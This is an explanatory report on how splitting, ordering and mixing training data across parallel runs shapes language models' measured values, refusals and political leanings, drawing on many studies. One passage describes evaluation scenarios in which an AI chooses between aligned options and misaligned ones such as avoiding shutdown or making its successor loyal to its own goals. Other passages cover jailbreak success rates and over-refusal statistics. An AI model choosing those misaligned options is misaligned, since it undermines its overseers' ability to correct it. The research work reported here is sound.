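# How splitting training data across parallel runs shapes the values each model learns

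## What it means to split data across training runs

A large language model learns its habits of answering, refusing and taking sides from the text it trains on. Developers usually train several models, often at once, on different parts or blends of the same data. They then compare the models, choose between them for each task or combine them into one. Both how they divide the data and how they combine the models can change what the resulting models tend to do. Researchers often call these tendencies a model's values. In this report, the word means only stable patterns in what a model observably favours, refuses or does, and implies nothing about inner experience.

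*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple case. The researchers first train one model on a mixed corpus. They then copy its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and continue training each copy on a single kind of text, with no communication between the copies. With four copies, one might continue on court opinions, another on scientific papers, a third on web pages and the last on computer code.

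Each of those four trainings is a run, which is one training process from a starting set of weights to a finished model. A run's shard is the part of the corpus it trains on, and a model trained mainly on one shard or domain is an expert. "Expert" can also mean a block of weights inside a larger model, if that block trained mainly on one domain. Every run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same shard with different seeds will not end with exactly the same weights.

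### Writing a split down

Suppose the corpus comes from $K$ sources, $D_1, \dots, D_K$. Run $k$ draws on them in the proportions

$$p_k = (p_{k,1}, \dots, p_{k,K}), \qquad p_{k,j} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{k,j} = 1.$$

This list of proportions is the run's data mixture. If $p_{k,1} = 0.3$, about three in ten of the run's samples come from $D_1$. Training on the mixture $p_k$ takes the model from weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_k$. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same formalism for a single run. The subscript $k$ on the mixture and the weights extends it to several runs.

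Most ways of dividing data turn out to be choices of $p_k$. Take an invented corpus in which four sources supply 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of the text:

| Kind of split | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | same | same | same |
| By domain | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| One shared mixture | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | same | same | same |
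| Different mixtures | (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.25) |

In a random split, every shard has roughly the composition of the whole. Statisticians call such shards i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Shards whose contents differ systematically, as in the split by domain, are non-i.i.d. A random split and a shared mixture at the natural proportions have the same $p_k$, even though random shards have no documents in common and runs with a shared mixture may train on the same ones. The difference hardly matters in a corpus of billions of documents, but it might in a set of a few thousand examples of good answers.

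A shared mixture can differ from the natural proportions. Chen and colleagues describe a common rule, temperature sampling, which replaces each source's natural share $q_j$ with $q_j^{1/T} / \sum_i q_i^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$ the shares stay the same, and as $T$ grows they approach equality. At $T = 3.33$, a setting that several multilingual models have used, the 5 per cent source above rises to about 17 per cent and the 60 per cent source falls to about 35 per cent.

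Whoever splits the data decides what counts as a source. Li and colleagues define a domain by where a document came from, which is easy to check. But $D_j$ could also be the text from one year or the judgements of one group of people, in which case the same notation describes a split by time or by population. Because $p_k$ doesn't capture differences that the labels leave out, two runs with the same share of "web text" may have trained on text with quite different politics.

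### Stages of training

The mixture can also change during a run. This schedule, written $p_k(t)$, is called a curriculum. The term once meant moving from easy examples to hard ones, but Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that it now covers any deliberate ordering of the data.

Nearly every current model has a coarse curriculum, because its training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text at scale. Midtraining is a shorter late stage on selected text. The term has no standard definition, but Liu, Neubig and Xiong use it for an intermediate phase that adds specialised material while keeping some general text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO),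 which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) went through about 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, then 2.15 million conversations of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs of DPO. A developer can split the data at any of these stages. $\theta_0$ means the weights at the point where the runs split. These are random numbers if the runs split before pretraining, and the weights of a capable model if they split at SFT. The same division of topics could have different effects in the two cases.

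### Why developers split data, and what they do with the results

The most common reason to split data across runs is to find out which mixture works best. Testing hundreds of mixtures at full size would take too much compute, so developers train a swarm of small proxy models, one per mixture, and use their scores to predict the best mixture for the large model. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) analyses one such project, RegMix, which trained 512 models of a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 domains. *LinMix* (2026) searches for better weights in the same way, starting from the natural proportions. *Olmix* (2026) compares swarms in which every run draws on all domains with swarms in which some runs draw on only a few. Changing one ingredient and comparing the results is called an ablation, and such ablations supply much of the available evidence on how mixtures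 affect models.

Splitting data also lets groups within a large team work independently. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes six expert models trained separately from one instruction-tuned model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved text. Cohere merged the six, used reinforcement learning to train six more from the merged model, and then merged those. Each group could choose its own data and training method, and the safety group's data went mainly into one run.

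In other cases, the data's owner cannot share it for legal or commercial reasons. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is meant for owners such as hospitals and banks. Each owner trains an expert module on its own premises alongside a frozen public model, then shares the module but not the data. Removing the module later removes that owner's data from the combined model.

The last reason is hardware. In ordinary data-parallel training, many machines process different examples but pool their updates at every step, so there is only one model, and how the data is divided has little effect on it. This requires fast connections and machines that rarely fail. In DiLoCo, each "learner" is briefly a separate run, training alone on its own shard for many steps before the learners reconcile their weights. This suits slow links between data centres. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient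 Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the need for learners to wait for one another. In its simulation of 2.4 million failure-prone chips, useful working time rose from 40 per cent with one learner to 86 per cent with sixteen.

Once the runs are finished, developers have three main options.

They can keep the models apart, as when they compare proxy runs and throw them away.

A small component called a router can send each prompt or token to whichever expert suits it, as in FlexOlmo. Li and colleagues also use a softer version, in which all the experts predict the next word and those that best fit the preceding text get more weight.

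Or they can average the weights themselves, which is the simplest form of merging:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k w_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Some merging methods work instead with the task vector $\theta_k - \theta_0$, the change that one run made to its starting weights.

Developers of several 2026 models used another option, in which a new student model trains on its own attempts and the expert for each kind of task supplies the target probabilities for every token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using just two, an expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation. This is close to a split between capabilities and values, although no training set is purely one or the other.

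### How researchers measure values

The most direct test gives a model two actions and records which it picks. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The misaligned option always has a practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The score is the share of misaligned picks, averaged over eight prompt formats. These formats include both orders of the answers because models often pick whichever option comes first.

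A forced choice cannot register indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and between 48 and 100 per cent of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Allowing neutral answers also changed how well these stated values matched forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) found that answer format also matters. Models favoured protective values such as harmlessness in multiple choice, but moved towards personal values such as user autonomy in free-form answers.

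Survey questions, borrowed from instruments like the World Values Survey, allow comparison with human populations. They are noisy. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten such questions to twelve models, varying the seed and the wording, and computed

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

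where the numerator adds up one model's variation across seeds and across rewordings, and the denominator is the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Two models refused so many questions that they had no position on the cultural map at all. Sibling runs that share a $\theta_0$ probably differ less than models from different companies, so the same noise would count for more between them.

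The way a model generates its answers also affects its measured distance from a population. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let one Mistral model reason before each answer and measured its squared distance from American respondents. The distance was 0.022 when he sampled many answers, about the gap between two Western countries. It was 0.188 when he took only the most likely word at each step, more than the gap between the United States and Iran.

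Refusal rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. A model that refuses a tenth of its prompts may be refusing the dangerous ones or a random selection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore separates over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, from harmful compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows that ranking models by overall refusal rate puts them in the wrong order for safety, because the rate does not show whether they refuse the right prompts.

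The most detailed method ranks many values at once. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated several hundred thousand requests that set one value against another, such as business results against strict accuracy. For each request another model drew up a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed every answer on the scale for both values. The value with the higher score wins that contest. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of model behind chess ratings, then turns thousands of contests into one ranking. It gives each value $a$ a strength $s_a$ such that

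$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}.$$

Only the difference in strength matters. Tim Hua and colleagues fitted such rankings to the dataset in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), with an extra term for requests phrased to favour one side. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" came out 1.73 above "narrative restraint", which implies that it wins about 85 per cent of contests. For Grok 4 the gap was 7.10, which implies that it nearly always wins. On contests held back from the fitting, the rankings predicted the winner 88 per cent of the time for Grok 4 but only 62 per cent for o4-mini, not far above chance, so a single ranking may describe some models poorly. The rankings also only partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations.

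Refusals also complicate comparisons of these rankings between runs. For some values in the dataset, such as "intellectual property rights", the response that scores 6 is consistently a refusal, so a model that refuses readily will seem to value them highly. Claude models' rankings correlate strongly with how often a value's top-scoring response is a refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 correlate just as clearly in the opposite direction. Rewriting the requests and scales to exclude refusals weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. If one run's shard contained the safety examples and another's did not, the two rankings could therefore differ on dozens of values even if the models differed mainly in willingness to refuse. It is worth measuring refusal separately before interpreting the rest of the list.

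*EigenBench* (2025) tested five models under five personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and attributed 79 per cent of the variance in their scores to the persona and 21 per cent to the model. The models do differ, but a system prompt can easily outweigh that difference.

### Where the evidence is thin

An experiment designed to answer this question would divide one corpus in several ways among runs with the same $\theta_0$ and the same amount of training, repeat this with several seeds, and then measure the models' values. Few studies come close. Data-mixing research varies $p_k$ systematically, but Chen and colleagues report that it usually judges the outcome by loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Li and colleagues compared random and domain splits of one corpus, but they measured perplexity, which is another form of this loss.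 *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that work on DiLoCo also tends to rely on loss. Loss is a poor measure of values because two models can predict text equally well and still refuse different requests.

Tice and colleagues measured something like values, and kept the model design and post-training fixed. But their four runs used different text: one corpus lost most of its text about AI, and two gained synthetic documents. The comparison tests the effect of adding or removing text, so the effect of dividing a fixed body of text has to be inferred. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which probably partly explains why controlled comparisons at this scale stop at a handful of models.

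## Runs given the same data in a different order or with a different seed

Two models trained on the same data differ somewhat if the data order or the seed differs. Models trained on different shards will therefore differ somewhat whatever the shards contain, and the difference between runs on the same data is the baseline for judging whether a split had an effect.

Measured differences between runs on the same data have several causes. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights that begin as random numbers. Graphics processors add tiny rounding differences that the seed does not control. Testing adds more noise, because a model that samples its words can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

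### Repeated fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets, and repeated every run five times with different seeds. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call its harmfulness score. Fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

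That was the most extreme gap they found, and some of it may be test noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single fixed model switched between refusing and complying on 12 to 24 per cent of prompts across five sampling seeds at temperature 1, a setting that makes word choice fairly random. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the likeliest word, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts got inconsistent results, probably because of rounding differences and inconsistent grading. But many of these switches cancel out in an average. For a score on 440 prompts, random sampling should produce a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points, so much of the nine-point gap probably comes from training.

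Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a check closer to a random split in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned models on invented documents about the coding style that different authorities prefer, to see whose preference the models would follow. For one such setting, they drew five training corpora from a single pool and trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on each. The five finished models chose one of the two styles in 82 to 86 per cent of their answers, compared with 82 to 88 per cent at an earlier checkpoint. Each figure is based on only 200 to 245 answers, so test noise could explain the whole spread. The effects they were studying were much larger, typically 30 to 60 percentage points.

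This is only partly reassuring, because any two of the five corpora shared 81 to 84 per cent of their documents, whereas the shards of a random split share none. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the spread as a lower bound. They also found that changing the number of training tokens did change the rate, so two shards with the same kind of content but different sizes could produce different models.

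### Repeated pretraining

Repeating a pretraining run costs far more, and few groups have done it while measuring behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 existing base models of a billion parameters each, with three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes (corpora that differ in their sources, filtering or mixing). They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

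The correlations below compare two models' failure rates prompt by prompt, after a correction for sampling noise:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different post-training order | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with a different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed changed which prompts a model failed on, and changing the corpus as well made little further difference. The data had more influence on the overall failure rate. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in that rate between models, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the recipe runs from 12 to 70 per cent), but on the central estimate about half of the variation came from chance. The data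 could have a larger effect if the models learned to refuse from different safety data or if the recipes divided text by viewpoint, neither of which happened here.

Using the same seed for both runs does not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware with its original seed, and the new models resembled the original and each other barely more than models trained with different seeds did. Starting both runs from the same trained weights helps much more, because runs that branch from one pretrained model keep most of its pattern of refusals. A comparison of shards in post-training therefore starts with far less noise than one that splits the data before pretraining.

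In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where a number mentioned in the question shifts the answer. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. Scores averaged over the three seeds partly matched those of the original released models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

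The researchers then tested whether the models' bias patterns grouped better by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and better separated. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random. Even the grouping by base model was loose, but the base model mattered more than the instruction data.

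It is less clear that the pretraining *data* mattered more. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus, and the experiment included only one pretraining run of each. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that random variation between runs could account for a sizeable part of the effect Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose runs on the same shard differ in some score with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer trains $n$ runs on each of two shards. Even if the shards are equivalent, the difference between the two average scores has standard deviation

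$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Fraser and colleagues' nine-point range over five runs implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 4 points. With one run per shard, equivalent shards could therefore easily differ by up to about 11 points by chance. Five runs per shard reduce that to about 5 points. Adding test prompts takes less compute than training more runs but reduces only the test noise. A developer who compares fifty values at once should expect two or three to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so a single pair of runs can easily suggest a plausible but mistaken account of what each model learned from its shard.

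### Why order changes the weights

The order of the data is one of the things a seed sets, but a developer can also choose it. If training simply added up a fixed contribution from each example, order would not matter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, write out the update that Adam, a standard training algorithm, makes at each step. In slightly adapted notation it is

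$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\Gamma(\theta_t, B_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the step size) and $\Gamma$ is the direction and relative size of the change. Because $\Gamma$ depends on the current weights, every batch acts on whatever the earlier batches left behind.

The order of the data can change the result even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, example A pulls it towards 1, example B pulls it towards −1, and each step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance. With $\eta = 0.5$, A moves the weight to 0.5 and B then moves it to −0.25. In the opposite order the weight ends at +0.25. The weight ends closer to the later example's target because the later step partly undoes the earlier one. This kind of forgetting can also affect safety training when it is followed by fine-tuning on something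 else or by late reinforcement learning.

If the learning rate instead falls from 0.5 on the first step to 0.1 on the second, A followed by B ends at 0.35 and B followed by A ends at −0.35, so the *earlier* example has more influence. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which counteracts the advantage of coming last. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger in a real model.

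For two batches and plain gradient descent, the gap between the two orders is approximately

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx (\eta_1 - \eta_2)(g_B - g_A) + \eta_1\eta_2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how those gradients change as the weights move. The first term comes from the changing learning rate and disappears if the rate is constant. The second arises because training on A changes B's gradient, and vice versa. Over a long run, early text can therefore affect what the model learns from later text, even when the two are about different things. Adam also makes the result depend on order, because it scales each step by running averages of past gradients.

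Tamine and colleagues describe an idealised case in which order makes no difference. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, consider DPO and related methods applied to one source of preferences after another. Each stage takes the model from the previous stage as its reference, and the loss depends only on how far the new model's probabilities move from that reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique, source $i$ adds a fixed amount $f_i(x,y)$ to the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

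$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x,y) - c(x).$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_S$ is the model after training on all the sources in the set $S$, and $c(x)$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Because a sum is the same in any order, the order of the sources does not affect the optimum. In practice, training stops before reaching the optimum, so order can matter.

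The result also depends on each stage training the model toward a *relative* shift. SFT trains it toward particular answers, so longer training doesn't make the order irrelevant. In the one-weight example, more steps on B would only bring the weight closer to −1 and erase more of A.

### Effects on loss and training stability

The cleanest pretraining experiments on data order have not measured the models' values. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same samples, either shuffled or sorted by a linguistic score such as word frequency. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters, but the differences in stability had narrowed by 410 million.

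Their most useful finding for data splits is that sorting by one property also sorts by others. Ordering the samples by word frequency put more computer code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. A developer who sorts a corpus by difficulty may therefore also change when the model sees each domain, and perhaps when it sees the attitudes common in that domain. If the model's behaviour then changes, the ordering by difficulty may not be the cause.

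Order can also have lasting effects. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) selected 1.2 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the training text, that would help a 1.5-billion-parameter model learn to retrieve information from its context. They moved these tokens to the start of the run without changing the total set of training text. The reordered run reached the ordinary run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and stayed ahead to the end. However, the comparison measured only how well the models predicted held-out text.

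### Effects of order in preference training

Post-training experiments measure behaviour more often. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes a method meant to stop training on one goal from interfering with another, and includes a test of harmlessness and helpfulness training in both orders. When harmlessness came first, 88.1 per cent of responses were harmless and the model won 71.1 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. When helpfulness came first, the figures were 92.7 and 61.9 per cent. Each goal did better when its data came last, though the averages of the two scores are close (79.6 and 77.3). The difference in harmlessness is small enough to be seed noise, and the difference in helpfulness is about as large as the widest gap Fraser and colleagues found between seeds.

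Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested a more elaborate order. They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed, and trained them with DPO on pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. To rate a pair's difficulty, they had the model answer the prompt before DPO and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. Pairs counted as easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe one.

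Their method, Staged-Competence, splits the pairs into three stages from easy to hard. Within each stage, training draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference for DPO. Kumar and colleagues compared this with standard DPO and with methods that use only some of its parts. The averages below cover three models, three seeds and three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data:

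| Method | Change from standard DPO | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | None (random order) | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, with a new reference after each | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | A growing pool of pairs | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Stages, new references and growing pools | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence also cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4 to 20.9 per cent. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero, and scores on two capability tests changed by at most about 3 points.

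Order explains only part of the 13.6 points. The fixed sequence, which changes only the order, accounts for about 4. A growing pool also changes the mixture, because easy pairs are eligible for longer and training draws on them more often. Updating the reference changes the training objective. In Tamine and colleagues' idealised account, this lets the shifts from successive stages add up, which may help explain why the final models separated safe from unsafe answers by a margin about 2.5 times as large.

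Repeating runs with different seeds helps show which gains are larger than the noise. On the AdvBench benchmark, the Qwen model gave 45.9 per cent harmful responses after standard DPO, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points across three seeds. The fixed sequence reduced this to 41.2 per cent, a change well within the noise, while Staged-Competence reduced it to 9.7 per cent, far outside it. For the Yi model on the same benchmark, the standard deviation under standard DPO was only 0.2 points, so a noise estimate from one model may be useless for another.

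The gains may also be smaller in ordinary use. When Kumar and colleagues kept the models' original safety training, harmful responses were already rare, and the curriculum kept them as rare or made them slightly rarer.

### Introducing safety data early or late in pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing during pretraining in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Every run began with text that had been rated safe automatically. In three runs, the researchers added material made from harmful web text, either at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens (120 billion) or after 60 per cent (360 billion). This material consisted of passages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A fourth run, labelled 100 per cent,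 used only safe text.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a special marker through the harmful examples so that the model learned to associate it with unsafe content. SafeBeam, a cautious method of generating answers, relies on this association. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

Sam and colleagues tested the base models, then the same models after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and then again after a harmless round of fine-tuning on school mathematics. They also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to break their refusals. The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

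| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, a delayed start made the models more robust, most clearly after the mathematics training. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. Starting immediately made the models easier to steer with SafeBeam, except under optimised attacks, where the later starts did better. An early start didn't reduce capability. The four runs, ordered from the earliest start to none, averaged 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 per cent on seven benchmarks.

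Sam and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety examples can teach it more than shallow rules. SafeBeam instead relies on a strong link between the marker and harmful content, which more exposure would reinforce. In support of this, they found that models with an early start separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal activations.

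These runs differ in how long they train on the mixture that includes safety material, as well as in when they start. A run that starts at 20 per cent trains on 480 billion tokens of the mixture, and one that starts at 60 per cent trains on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter too. But the same pattern could appear if a moderate amount works best. Tice and colleagues found that using documents about aligned AI in midtraining alone captured most of their benefit, which also suggests that material added later can have much of the effect.

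The error bars for ordinary sampling reflect only repeated sampling of each model's answers, not the variation between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues found to be large. With only four starting points, one unusually safe run could make the middle of pretraining look like the best time to start. A stronger test would give every run the same safety documents, change only their position in the training order, and repeat each position with several pretraining seeds.

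## Pretraining runs given different text

Two runs on the same data can differ by several points on a test of behaviour. Several research groups have given each run different text, such as partisan news, documents about how AI systems behave, or reports on animal welfare, and then measured what the finished models chose or favoured.

### Six political corpora

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They made six copies each of two language models from 2019, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They then pretrained each copy of a model further on a different corpus. Three corpora came from news outlets and three from Reddit. Each source supplied one left-leaning corpus, one right-leaning corpus and one from the centre, which for Reddit meant forums that were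 not about politics. The researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. All six copies of a model began from the same weights, so they are runs with one $\theta_0$ and different shards.

The shards were similar but not identical in size. Judging by the number and average length of the posts, the Reddit corpora each held between about 33 and 47 million tokens, and the right-leaning one was the largest.

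The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a person on two scales from −10 to 10. One scale runs from liberal to conservative on social questions, and the other from left to right on economic ones. Because RoBERTa cannot answer a questionnaire directly, the researchers had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with the statement.

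The scores mostly moved in the expected direction. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other changes were small. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while the news corpora changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not bring its scores near either end of the scales.

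Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases the run on later text ended further from the centre than the run on earlier text. They read this as a sign that the models picked up growing polarisation. But the later Reddit corpora were also bigger (the left-leaning one had about 558,000 posts, compared with 238,000 in the earlier one), so those runs had more partisan text to learn from.

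The researchers then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for all five. Overall accuracy barely differed. The differences appeared when they scored each target group separately:

| Target of the hate speech | News, left | Reddit, left | News, right | Reddit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
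| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Left-leaning text helped the models recognise hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning text helped them recognise hate against white people and men, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two news models did almost equally well at recognising hate against white people, and the right-leaning Reddit model was the worst of the four at recognising hate against men.

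The pattern was similar for political misinformation. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. On this task, overall performance also fell, from 88.8 for the original RoBERTa to 86.0 after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. Identical fine-tuning did not erase what the models had learned from their shards, and the differences appeared in a task that did not involve giving a political opinion.

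Combining the partisan models gave better results than using any one of them alone. On misinformation, the combination scored 90.9 and the best single model scored 88.6. The variety of viewpoints may not explain the improvement, because combining models often helps even when they trained on the same data, and Feng and colleagues compared the combination only with single models.

Feng and colleagues list several criticisms of the compass test, including vague statements, an unclear scoring method, a libertarian bias and a focus on Western debates. Its two scores also hide differences between issues, because a person or model can be liberal on one social issue and conservative on another. When the researchers reworded the prompts and statements, the models' answers were only moderately stable. A six-point move is probably real, but an average change of 0.6 points on a 20-point scale could easily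 depend on the wording.

### Political content in the data of more recent models

Few developers would train a model on partisan Reddit posts alone. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures the political content of ordinary corpora, using samples of the training data for three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their corpora overlap very little. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and a tie-breaking rule settled disagreements.

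| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

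All six datasets lean left, and the post-training sets contain less political text but lean left more strongly. The real ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be even higher, because when tested on human-labelled news articles, the classifier found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, compared with 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then looked at eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue they scored a dataset's stance as

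$$\frac{S - O}{S + O},$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. They scored the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions and with 30 sampled answers per version. Across the eight issues, the stances of a model and its training data had an average correlation of 0.88. The weakest link was Pythia's, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

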